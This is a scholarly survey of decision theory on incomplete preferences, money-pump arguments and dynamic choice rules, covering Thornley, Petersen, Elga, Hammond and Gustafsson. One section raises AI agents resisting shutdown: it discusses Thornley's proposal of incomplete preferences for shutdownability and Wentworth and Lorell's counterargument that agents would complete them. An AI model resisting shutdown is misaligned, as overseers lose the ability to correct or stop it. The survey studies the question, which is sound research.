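Thornley proposed that an agent should never choose an option that it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent may keep A or trade it for B, but once it has traded, it must refuse A-minus.

An agent that looks ahead can follow this rule without acting against its preferences. Suppose it turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would have done this only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, since strict preference is transitive, and the agent would not have turned down X.

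The argument assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Thornley argues that if an agent lacks this knowledge or ability, its losses need not indicate any fault in its preferences.

As stated, the rule applies only to options the agent has already turned down, so it does not settle the mirror case, where an agent that keeps A has not yet turned down a direct offer of A-plus. Thornley later proposed a broader version called Caprice, named after a rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. Under Caprice, an agent that sees it can reach A-plus through B makes at least the first swap. It may then take A-plus or keep B, since it cannot compare them.

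The simple rule also needs restating for trees with chance points. Suppose an agent gives up a sure 0.45 for a coin toss that pays 1 on heads and offers a choice between 0.1 and 0.2 on tails. Tossing is worth 0.6 if the agent will take the 0.2, so this is a good decision. But if the coin lands tails, both remaining options are worse than the 0.45 it turned down, and the simple rule forbids both. The agent should compare the sure amount with the whole plan of tossing, including what it would have received on heads.

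### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Petersen gives a formal rule of this kind. It builds on strong maximality, the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule for choosing from a single menu. Under strong maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another on the menu, then any remaining option that it ranks equal to an eliminated one. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not fully transitive, which Petersen's main results allow.

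The rule for sequences, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. At each choice point, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still open to it. Among these, it drops any that fared worse than the others in an earlier comparison. In the first tree, B and A-minus are both acceptable at the second choice, but the agent keeps B because it had already ruled out A-minus in favour of A at the start.

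The rules allow the agent to end with the following options:

| Rule | B, then A-minus | B, then A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity at each choice | A, B or A-minus | A, B or A-plus |
| Swap only for something strictly better | A | A |
| Thornley's simple rule | A or B | A, B or A-plus |
| Petersen's rule | A or B | B or A-plus |

Only Petersen's rule and the broader version of Thornley's avoid both the sure loss and the missed gain. Both also leave the agent a choice between two acceptable endings in each tree.

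Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic when it knows what each choice will lead to, meaning that a plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable as the agent proceeds, and anything it finds acceptable later would have been acceptable at the start. This holds even for a naive agent, which reconsiders its plans at every step. When outcomes also depend on chance, the result holds for a naive agent if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent, which works backwards from the final choices, does not need that condition.

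*Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, the abstract of a talk on these results, says that the usual rule of avoiding options to which the agent prefers something else does not guarantee consistency over time, even when combined with backward induction. This is because backward induction compares options locally. B and A-minus are both acceptable when they are the only options, but A-minus is not once A is included.

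The agent therefore has to foresee at the start where each branch leads and remember at the second choice that A was once available. If it gave up A for B, it must refuse A-minus, which an agent that began with B may accept. If it forgets how it came to hold B, it becomes vulnerable to the pump again. This dependence on the past resembles resolute choice, although the agent uses the past only to choose between options that its preferences leave open.

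The results do not cover every agent that follows the unanimity rule. When there are chance points, Petersen assumes the agent has one probability for each event and only its values are unsettled. The results without chance points apply to bets A and B, since the agent can treat each bet as a single option. But they do not automatically extend to an agent that has a set of probabilities and learns about E between choices.

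### A contract that fills the gaps

Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they will not resist being shut down. In response, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such preferences has an incentive to complete them. They treat the agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any swap. Their example is a shared pizza, for which the two authors have these utilities:

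| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they cannot compare anchovy with either. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. This is the mirror case again, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A-plus.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two sign a contract before any offers arrive. Suppose they start with mushroom on 40 of 60 evenings and anchovy on the other 20. On each mushroom evening someone offers them anchovy, and on each anchovy evening someone offers pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have and each gets a total utility of 100.

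If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy on 40 evenings and pepperoni on 20. David's total rises to 160 but John's stays at 100, so John has no reason to sign. They can solve this by randomizing. David gives up his veto for certain, and John gives up his with probability one half. On average, they then eat each topping on 20 evenings, and each man's total is 120. Compared with keeping both vetoes, they eat the same amount of anchovy on average, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings.

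The same method applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare either with a third. By filling the gaps at random with the right probabilities, the agent can shift some probability from the worse option to the better one. If the agent's preferences contain no such trio, a utility function can represent them by treating every remaining gap as a tie. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without such a trio are stable, because an agent with any other preferences would do better to change them.

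The paper also points out weaknesses in the argument. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. The paper suggests this could make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the agent's preferences in advance. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, because otherwise there may be no set of probabilities that appeals to both.

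### What foresight changes

Thornley replied that the contract helps only because the pair use a short-sighted veto. If they knew that pepperoni would follow anchovy, a foresighted rule would already tell them to make the first swap. If they did not know, they would miss the pepperoni without realizing it, and so would have no reason to change their preferences. Someone else could design their preferences with the missed offers in mind, but might also have reasons to leave those preferences incomplete.

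Filling the gaps does not always help a short-sighted agent, either. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and an improved version of the option it chooses may lie hidden behind the one it rejects. A-plus lies behind B half the time, and B-plus, bet B with a bonus of 0.01, lies behind A the other half. If the agent chooses A with probability q, its chance of missing an improvement to the bet it chose is

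0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5.

Always choosing A or always choosing B leaves this chance the same, but if A-plus is the hidden option 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces it to 40%. Thornley points out that foresight would reduce it to zero while leaving the agent's preferences incomplete.

Wentworth answered that even a foresighted agent may not know which offers it will receive. Thornley solves this by treating the uncertain offer as a chance point. Suppose that after swapping A for B, the agent has an even chance of being offered A-plus for B, and that it would accept. Swapping is then worth 0.505 whatever the probability of E. Since A is worth between 0.25 and 0.75, the agent cannot compare keeping A with swapping and may do either.

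Another commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the agent should swap. If the second offer comes, swapping gives it A-plus, which is better than A. If not, swapping gives it B, which it cannot compare with A. Swapping is therefore sometimes better and never worse. Thornley replied that an agent that judged gambles this way would have cyclic preferences. Consider three gambles on a draw with three equally likely results:

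| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A-plus | B | A |
| Second | A | A-plus | B |
| Third | B | A | A-plus |

By the commenter's standard, the first gamble beats the second because it is better on red and incomparable on green and blue. For similar reasons, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, even though all three give the same prizes with the same probabilities. An agent that followed this standard would strictly prefer each gamble to the next in a cycle, which would expose it to a money pump that its preferences compel it to go through.

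This reply allows the agent to keep A, but it depends on what counts as a dominated plan. Keeping A could count as dominated if swapping were better in every state of the world, or if the agent preferred swapping at the outset. Neither is true here, so the agent is safe on both standards, even if it later regrets missing A-plus.

### Whether the gaps survive

Petersen's rule stops the pumps, but Wentworth objected that it does so by completing the agent's preferences. The agent starts by picking one of several acceptable plans, and from then on behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan.

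The pizza contract shows why this is a natural way to describe the agent. A single agent that gave John's utilities twice the weight of David's would score mushroom and anchovy at 5 each and pepperoni at 8. It would always be willing to swap anchovy for pepperoni and could toss a coin to choose between mushroom and anchovy, so it could follow the contract's plan exactly. Anyone who watched the pair follow this plan could not tell that they had ever had incomplete preferences.

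Petersen replies that this confuses what the agent does with what its preferences require. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set out for the water. An agent that chooses B from a menu of A, A-plus and B might likewise choose A-plus the next time, so one choice doesn't show that it strictly prefers B. Nor is it indifferent between B and A-plus, because it would then have to prefer B to A, and it may choose A when those are the only options.

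Thornley gives an example in which an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B-plus. If the agent had complete preferences and made the first two swaps by comparing A with B, it would have to be indifferent between them, so it would accept B-plus. But the commenter pointed out that an agent that likes A best could also make the first two swaps, since it loses nothing and still ends up with A.

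The two sides therefore use different tests. Wentworth asks whether some complete ranking could explain what the agent does on a particular occasion, and often one could. Petersen and Thornley look for a single complete ranking that explains everything the agent might do in different situations, and there isn't one. Their test is better for deciding whether the agent has incomplete preferences. But anyone relying on those preferences to make the agent behave in a certain way also has to consider what it does after it picks a plan.

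Thornley conceded that an agent has a reason to protect a strict preference but no such reason to protect a gap. Losing a strict preference would lead to choices that the agent now dislikes. If an agent with a gap between A and B came to prefer A, it would choose A, which it already considers acceptable. The replies to Wentworth and Lorell thus show that a foresighted agent gains nothing by completing its preferences, but not that it would object to doing so.

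An unforeseen offer can make an agent act as if it had a preference between two options it cannot compare. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, thinking that this is the last offer, and then someone offers it A-minus, which is worse than A. The agent cannot compare B with A-minus, but it must keep B if it is never to take something worse than an option it knew it could have had. An agent that had started with B could have chosen either.

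Petersen shows that such effects have limits. In trees without chance points, no gap closes if the unexpected choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If new options appear, one can sort all the options into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent then remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes.

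This limit assumes that comparability is transitive, which is not true of the bets on E. The agent can compare A with A less a fee of 0.6, and it can compare A less the fee with B, which is better on every probability function in its set. But it cannot compare A with B. The bets therefore do not sort into separate classes, so this way of counting does not show how much freedom an agent with a set of probabilities would keep.

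### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) raises a similar problem for agents with sets of probabilities. He describes two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers the agent the first bet, then offers the second as soon as the agent has decided on the first. The agent cares only about money, knows about both offers in advance and does not change its mind about H in between.

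Suppose the agent judges only that the probability of H lies between 10% and 80%. It has four plans:

| Plan | If H | If not H | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Accept only the first | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Accept only the second | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each bet, on its own, is incomparable with refusing it, so the unanimity rule permits the agent to refuse both. If it does, it gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed it $5. As in the mirror case, the agent can reach a sure gain only by first taking an option that it cannot compare with what it has.

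An agent with one exact probability does not have this problem. It accepts the first bet if its probability for H is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%, so it always accepts at least one. Elga argues that every perfectly rational agent must also accept at least one. He offers no further argument for this premise, but asks readers to imagine an agent that refuses both bets and judge for themselves.

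An agent with a set of probabilities can meet this requirement by using the midpoint of its range, which in this example means betting as if H had probability 45%. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact probability is also too thin to support an exact price for a bet. The agent could instead narrow its range to between 60% and 80% after it refuses the first bet. But refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather, just as putting on a raincoat is not evidence that it will rain.

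The agent could instead keep its opinions and plan to accept the second bet if it refuses the first. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the first bet and is now offered the second. In the other, she is offered only the second. Accepting or refusing the second bet has the same consequences in both situations, so Elga concludes that Sally cannot be free to refuse it in one but not the other. Having planned to accept it makes no difference, because she doesn't mind breaking a plan.

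Elga makes the same objection to a rule that judges whole sequences of choices, a proposal he adapts partly from Weatherson's Caprice. The objection therefore also applies to Thornley's and Petersen's rules, which require Sally to accept the second bet after she has refused the first. The objection relies on separability, so someone who accepts it cannot use either rule to defend the agent.

### Replies to Elga

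Levi had already faced a similar case and accepted the result. He thought an agent need not rely on the same probability function in two separate choices, and that requiring this would make its judgements too rigid over time. His position is consistent, but it implies that a rational agent may knowingly pass up a sure gain. It is also harder to defend when the agent knows about both bets in advance and can see that refusing both is worse than accepting both.

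Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not shown that all rules for sets of probabilities fail. Elga's calculation treats each bet as if it were the only one, although the agent knows it will be offered a second. If H is true, an agent that accepts the first bet loses $10 if it refuses the second, but gains $5 if it accepts both. An agent that knows the whole sequence should take its later choice into account when it evaluates the first bet.

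Foresight protects an agent that follows the unanimity rule only if the agent expects to accept the second bet after accepting the first. Its preferences permit it to accept or refuse at that point. Suppose it expects to accept, and also expects to refuse the second bet if it refuses the first. Accepting the first bet then leads to a sure $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent must accept. But if it expects to refuse the second bet whatever it does now, accepting the first bet is incomparable with getting nothing, and it may still refuse both.

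Chandler also proposes a principle slightly weaker than Elga's. It requires the agent to accept a bet only when a further condition holds. At least one well-known rule for sets of probabilities satisfies this principle, but the most permissive rules do not. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger version. This shifts the dispute from whether agents may have sets of probabilities to how much freedom a rule for using them should allow.

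Elga himself accepted the reply about maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdrew the claim that a maximin agent may refuse both bets, crediting Seidenfeld and, independently, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maximin agent that has accepted the first bet will accept the second, because $5 for certain is better than a worst case of −$5. If it has refused the first, it will also refuse the second, whose worst case is −$7.50. The agent can foresee that accepting the first bet leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so it accepts both.

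The rule that violates independence therefore passes Elga's test, while the unanimity rule can fail it, which reverses the result of the substitution test. A maximin agent can predict its second choice from its own ranking, and in this tree the prediction leads it to the sure gain. But in other trees, as Elga notes, the same agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. An agent that follows the unanimity rule can also ensure that it accepts at least one bet, but if it refuses the first, it must let that refusal affect its choice about the second.

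## The case that neither axiom can be given up

An agent that follows the unanimity rule can choose badly when offered Elga's bets, and one that follows maximin fails the substitution test. Orthodox decision theorists think both agents are irrational, so for them Seidenfeld's question is only a comparison of two faults. In *Orderly Decision Theory*, a comment on Seidenfeld's essay, Hammond (1988) opposed weakening either axiom. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) observed that even most critics of expected utility theory accept that a rational agent has a preference ordering. He named Levi, Seidenfeld and the economist Truman Bewley as exceptions. Hammond set out to prove that sensible behaviour must reveal a preference ordering, rather than assuming one.

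### Hammond's theorem

The proof appears in Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. It concerns a rule that tells the agent which moves are acceptable at every choice point of a decision tree. The rule may accept several moves but must always accept at least one. Hammond adds three premises:

1. Only consequences matter. If two trees put the same outcomes within the agent's reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same outcomes in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
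2. Behaviour in part of a tree matches behaviour in that part taken alone. At a later choice point, the agent accepts the moves it would accept if the tree began there.
3. The rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the outcomes.

The first premise treats the agent's behaviour as a way of choosing from menus. X is defined to rank at least as high as Y if the agent may take X when X and Y are the only options. The agent has to take one of them, so this holds in at least one direction for any pair, which makes the ranking complete by definition.

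The argument for transitivity is longer. Suppose X is acceptable on a menu that also contains Y. Hammond builds a tree in which the agent either takes one of the other options at once or goes on to a choice between X and Y. X must be acceptable in this tree too, so the agent may go on and take it. By the second premise, X is then also acceptable when Y is the only alternative. If Y is acceptable in that pair, the agent may go on and take Y, so Y is acceptable on the full menu.

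Suppose that X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z. At least one option on the menu of all three must be acceptable. If Z is acceptable, so is Y, and if Y is acceptable, so is X. X is therefore acceptable in every case, which means it ranks at least as high as Z.

The argument for independence uses one more tree, in which a chance event leads with probability p to a choice between X and Y, and otherwise to Z. The agent can therefore get either a mixture of X and Z or a mixture of Y and Z. By the second premise, it accepts X at the later choice exactly when it would accept X if offered only X and Y. It therefore accepts the mixture with X exactly when it accepts X. Hammond has to exclude branches with probability zero, because a move the agent will never make cannot affect what it gets. If these branches were allowed, every move on them would be acceptable, and by the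 second premise every option would then be acceptable everywhere.

Each agent in the dispute breaks one of these premises, and which one depends on how it handles time. In one pump, an agent that follows the unanimity rule can swap bet A for B and then B for A-minus. From a single menu of all three, it would accept A or B but not A-minus. If it looks only at what can still happen, it may end up with A-minus, so its behaviour depends on the shape of the decision tree, which breaks the first premise. If it follows Petersen's rule, it refuses A-minus because it once had A, which breaks the second.

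The maximin agent can fail in the same two ways in the coin tree. The sophisticated version abandons the plan it would choose from a single menu of plans, which violates the first premise. The resolute version carries out that plan, which violates the second. Neither agent has an advantage by Hammond's premises alone.

### How much a consequence may include

Hammond replies to many objections by widening what counts as a consequence. If an agent reasonably cares about fairness or regret, the description of the outcome should include them. But this makes the third premise harder to defend, because an outcome such as "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" cannot occur in a tree without a toss.

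Gustafsson faces the same difficulty, since his arguments work only if their decision trees are possible. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. They would also rather go mountaineering than stay at home when mountaineering is the only alternative, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences form no cycle if "staying at home" is a different outcome in the two choices. But suppose the person also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. That completes a cycle, but no exploiter could offer a choice between those two outcomes, because mountaineering would then be an alternative to staying at home.

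Gustafsson answers that the person may reasonably care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives itself. Staying at home without being a coward can then appear in more than one decision tree, which makes the money pump possible. This answer works to the extent that what an agent cares about can be separated from the tree that produced it. That may not always be possible, since Machina's agent cares about risks it has already run.

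### Continuity and the 2022 restatement

The three premises give an ordering that satisfies independence, but they do not give a utility function. Gustafsson describes someone who would not accept any chance of sudden death for a second candy bar. That person's preferences can be complete, transitive and independent. Hammond's continuity premise excludes such preferences, and with it added, an agent must maximize expected utility.

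Gustafsson acknowledges that the case for continuity is weaker than the case for the other axioms. An agent that cannot accept any risk of death will pay a fixed amount to remove that risk, however small it is. An exploiter can therefore collect the payment at a tiny but nonzero cost, so Gustafsson calls this only almost a money pump. Rejecting continuity does not help defend incomplete preferences, however, since Hammond derives the ordering without it.

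Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilds the theorem around regret. His example is the statistician Leonard Savage's story of a man who buys a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond means regret over mistakes like this one, which the agent could have foreseen, not regret over bad luck.

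Hammond calls an agent's preferences prerational if some pattern of behaviour, across all finite decision trees, avoids every outcome that the agent could predict it would regret. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. He lists what this rules out, including incomparable options of the kind Chang defends, Allais's choices, and the use of a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

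In this version the agent may revise its plans as often as it likes. All that matters is what it actually does and whether a single way of choosing from menus explains the outcomes. The appeal to regret makes the premises more vivid but adds no independent reason to accept them. Hammond defines the regrettable options on a menu as those that are not acceptable, so an agent that is indifferent between A and B, or cannot compare them, does not regret taking B when it could have had A.

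### Behaving as if one's preferences were complete

Hammond counts an agent as indifferent between two options whenever it may take either, so a gap looks the same as a tie until a third option is added. An agent that follows the unanimity rule may take either A or B, and either B or A-plus, which is slightly better than A, but it must take A-plus over A. In Hammond's terms, it is indifferent between A and B and between B and A-plus but prefers A-plus to A, which violates transitivity.

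The theorem does more than relabel gaps as ties, because no agent that satisfies its premises can show the insensitivity to small improvements that distinguishes a gap from a tie. But the theorem is still about behaviour. Grilo posted a summary of the result, from *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), on a forum in August 2026. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that it shows only that one can represent an agent's behaviour as complete, whereas he wanted to know whether an agent must have complete preferences when it compares its options. Grilo agreed with this reading of the theorem.

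An agent could satisfy all of Hammond's premises and still have gaps in this sense. Suppose it thinks the probability of E could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and settles every choice by acting as if the probability were 0.6. It behaves exactly like an expected utility maximizer and always takes A over B. But it may not believe that A is the better bet, since it sees no evidence favoring 0.6 over 0.4.

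How much this preserves depends on why one wanted incomplete preferences. Levi wanted an agent's judgements to go no further than its inquiry, and this agent can meet that condition. But he also wanted a rule of choice that reflects the indeterminacy, and the agent has given that up. The agent is also open to Elga's objection to setting exact prices on thin evidence.

### Gustafsson's argument for independence

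Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to mentally rank two options when comparing them. Completeness then requires an agent to have a method that would produce a ranking for any pair. The agent does not need to have ranked every pair already, just as a calculator does not need to store every sum.

He defends several versions of independence, some stronger than others. The weakest forbids only reversals, in which an agent prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture of Y and Z to the mixture of X and Z. The maximin agent's ranking of A and the sure 0.4 reverses in this way when a coin toss mixes each with B.

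Suppose someone wants to exploit the agent, which holds a coin toss that gives it B on heads and A on tails, worth 0.5. The agent knows that if the coin lands tails, this person will offer it the sure 0.4 in exchange for A, and that it will accept. This makes the toss worth only 0.325. Before the toss, the same person offers not to make that offer in return for a fee of 0.1. With the fee subtracted, the original toss is worth 0.4, which is more than 0.325, so the agent pays. It ends up with 0.1 less in every state of the world than if it had refused both offers.

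In Gustafsson's 2020 article, the argument against such reversals needs two premises. The first is that an agent must not follow a plan at any point in a decision tree if it prefers another available plan. The second is that rational preferences must not force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation. The first premise is demanding, because the maximin agent prefers one plan before the toss and the opposite plan after it, and so violates the premise whatever it does.

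Allais's and Ellsberg's choices need separate treatment because on their own they do not include an outright reversal. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone faces Allais's first pair of gambles or the second. If they face the first pair, they hold gamble 2 and would pay a dollar to swap it for gamble 1. If they face the second, they hold gamble 3 and would pay a dollar to swap it for gamble 4. Before the coin lands, the gambles they hold give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The gambles they swap them for give the same chances, so they pay a dollar without changing their chances. The same construction works for Ellsberg's urn, where either pair of bets wins with probability one half whichever ball comes up.

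Neither result is strong enough for expected utility theory, which requires a strict preference to stay strict when both options are mixed in the same way with a third. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately implausible theory that has good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. A lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but mixing either with an equal chance of a cancelling outcome gives a value of zero, so the preference becomes indifference. The theory therefore violates full independence, even though it is complete, transitive and continuous and mixing never reverses a preference.

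To establish full independence, Gustafsson must also rule out the cases where the mixtures tie or are incomparable. He rules out ties using transitivity and a dominance principle. He rules out incomparability simply by assuming completeness, so his argument for full independence presupposes the other axiom.

### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that money-pump arguments could establish completeness. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents one that is meant to improve on the basic pump, in which the agent may lose but doesn't have to. In the new argument, the agent holds bet A and knows that it will receive up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one.

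| Offer | What the agent ends with if it accepts |
|---|---|
| First | A less 0.01 |
| Second | A less 0.02 |
| Third | B |
| Fourth | B less 0.01 |
| None accepted | A |

The pump relies on a principle of precaution. An agent must not pass up a sure option for a later choice that could leave it with a worse version of that option and could not leave it with anything it prefers. At the fourth offer, the agent may take either A, or B less 0.01. It must therefore take B at the third. At the second, it may take A less 0.02 or wait for B, because it cannot compare the two. Waiting at the first offer, which is A less 0.01, could lead to A less 0.02 and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A less 0.01. The agent must therefore accept the first offer, paying 0.01 for a bet it could have kept for free.

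Gustafsson derives precaution from the basic pump. He assumes that swapping A for B and then B for A-minus is irrational, and that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already at fault. The second step is not irrational, by separability, because the agent cannot compare B with A-minus, so the first step must be. He also assumes that whether a step is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first step is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

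This conclusion is hard to accept for an agent that knows how it will choose. The agent that always acts as if E had probability 0.6 would turn down all four offers and keep A. It can foresee this, so it has nothing to guard against, but precaution would still require it to pay 0.01. Gustafsson admits that the result may seem puzzling, but replies that the derivation makes no assumption about what the agent expects. He thinks the puzzlement comes from a related idea that conflicts with separability, namely that the agent would be irrational to depart from its usual way of breaking ties.

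An opponent can instead deny the premise that every irrational sequence contains an irrational step. Gustafsson defends this premise by arguing that people choose one step at a time, so a requirement on sequences that never forbids any step could not guide anyone. But an agent that expects to keep B does have guidance, since it can foresee where its first step leads. The argument is much more convincing against an agent that has no idea how it will break ties.

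### How the two arguments compare

| Assumption | No reversals | Completeness | Full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works backwards | yes | yes | yes |
| Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational | yes | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes | yes |
| The decision tree is possible | yes | yes | yes |
| Rational preferences never force an irrational choice | yes | yes | yes |
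| A strict preference survives some small cost | yes | no | yes |
| A gap survives a small cost to either option | no | yes | no |
| The three assumptions behind precaution | no | yes | no |
| Completeness and transitivity | no | no | yes |
| Making one possible outcome worse makes a lottery worse | no | no | yes |

Gustafsson finds the arguments for completeness and for independence compelling and does not say that either axiom is better supported. But the assumptions he lists suggest an order. The argument for the ban on reversals has the fewest and least controversial assumptions, followed by the argument for completeness. Full independence comes last because its argument builds on the one for completeness, so a reason to doubt any step in the argument for completeness is also a reason to doubt the argument for independence.

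This order favours the agent that drops completeness. The maximin agent breaks the ban on reversals, which holds whether or not preferences must be complete. The agent that follows the unanimity rule fully satisfies independence. It can escape the argument against it by rejecting precaution, which the argument against maximin does not use. Gustafsson can also defend the rule against cycles without assuming completeness, and Petersen needs that rule to show that incomplete preferences never force an agent into a sure loss.

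The advantage disappears for anyone who rejects separability, since all three arguments then fail. An agent that departs from its plan only when it prefers to can turn down every offer in the money pump for completeness. Gustafsson objects that once B is no longer available, the agent has lost its only reason not to plan on taking B less 0.01.

### When the best plans for a tree match the best plans for its parts

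Hammond's second premise has a counterpart for agents that choose a whole plan at the start. *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes 2009) compares two ways to find what such an agent accepts at a later choice point. The first lists the agent's acceptable plans for the whole tree and checks what they prescribe from that point on, and the second applies the agent's rule to the later part of the tree alone. The paper calls the agent's choices factual if the two methods always agree.

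In their example, someone can have scones, or decline them and then choose between cake and ice cream. The person accepts only two plans: having scones, or declining them and having ice cream. If they would also accept cake when the choice is only between cake and ice cream, then the earlier offer of scones affects the later choice, and they fail the test.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that an agent passes in every tree only if it chooses by a complete, transitive ranking. The crucial condition is that when a menu is shortened and some of its acceptable options remain, those options and no others are acceptable on the shorter menu. An agent that follows the unanimity rule accepts A and B from the menu of A, B and A-minus. When A is removed, it accepts both A-minus and B, although the condition permits only B. Levi's rule gives the same result, because A-minus is never the best option while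 A is available but beats B if E is probable enough.

Besides having a complete ranking, the agent must make the same choice when the options become part of a larger gamble that pays the same in every other event, whichever option is chosen. Maximin violates this condition, which is close to independence. Expected utility satisfies all the conditions, and Huntley and Troffaes know of no serious rule that does so without relying on probability and expected utility.

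Both agents therefore fail, but they fail in different ways, as their later choices in the two familiar trees show.

| Agent and later choice | What the best plans prescribe | What the agent accepts if the tree begins there |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: B or A-minus, after giving up A | B | B or A-minus |
| Maximin: A or a sure 0.4, after the coin lands tails | A | The sure 0.4 |

The agent that follows the unanimity rule still accepts what it planned but also finds another option acceptable, whereas the maximin agent rejects what it planned. Huntley and Troffaes show that a rule can produce only the first, milder failure if it selects the same plans whether the agent works backwards or compares all plans at the start. Levi's rule and the unanimity rule generally have this property, but maximin does not.

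The milder failure does not by itself harm the agent, which can carry out any plan it accepted without acting against a preference. The agent loses only if it takes one of the extra options, though the loss can then be large. The maximin agent, by contrast, must either abandon its plan or choose against its ranking of the options that remain.

Huntley and Troffaes think factuality is desirable and advise caution about rules that lack it. They note that an agent can pass a version of the test more easily if it decides which moves to keep at each choice point instead of choosing among whole plans. Their example is one of the methods in Seidenfeld's 1988 essay. But an agent that passes this way has to treat B and A-minus as it would if A had never been available, so it may take A-minus. To be sure of avoiding the loss, it would have to refuse the first swap, as Gustafsson's principle of precaution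 requires.

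## Does sticking to a plan cost both agents the same?

A maximin agent that keeps to its plan in the coin tree has to turn down something it now prefers, but an agent that follows the unanimity rule can keep to its plan in the money pump without doing so. The difference extends beyond these two trees. An agent whose preferences are incomplete but satisfy independence can carry out any plan that was undominated at the start without acting against a strict preference.

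### Why an undominated plan stays acceptable

Suppose an agent follows the unanimity rule and adopts a plan that no other plan in the tree beats on every probability function in the agent's set. Later the agent learns that some event F has occurred and reaches a choice point. Every function in the set gave F a probability above zero.

1. Suppose the agent now strictly prefers a different way of continuing. This alternative must then have the higher expected utility on every function, given F.
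2. At the start, the agent could have adopted a second plan that is the same as the first, except that it switches to the alternative at this point.
3. The two plans lead to the same results whenever F does not occur. On each function, the second plan is therefore better by the probability of F multiplied by the gap between the alternative and the planned continuation.
4. Both of these numbers are above zero on every function, so the agent preferred the second plan at the start. But the first plan was supposed to be undominated.

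At every choice point the plan reaches, the agent may find other continuations incomparable with the planned one, but it can't prefer any of them.

The argument for Levi's rule is shorter. An E-admissible plan is best on at least one function, and the rest of the plan must still be best on that function given F, because otherwise switching at that point would have improved the whole plan.

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) proves a general version for every rule that selects the same plans whether the agent compares them all at once or works backwards. If such a rule accepts a plan, it also accepts what the plan prescribes for each later part of the tree.

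### Where the proof relies on independence

The third step compares two plans only where they differ. Independence allows this. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) note in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* that, under this axiom, the ranking of two options depends only on the differences between their utilities, so whatever the plans share doesn't affect the comparison.

If F is the result of a fair coin toss, each plan is an equal mixture of what happens on heads and what happens on tails, so the axiom applies directly. For events without known probabilities, *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) also assumes that, on learning F, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it already preferred "X if F, otherwise nothing" to "Y if F, otherwise nothing".

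Under maximin, the part that two plans share can affect which plan is better. In the coin tree, taking the sure 0.4 instead of A is better considering only what follows tails, but it makes the whole plan worse because only A offsets the bet on the heads branch.

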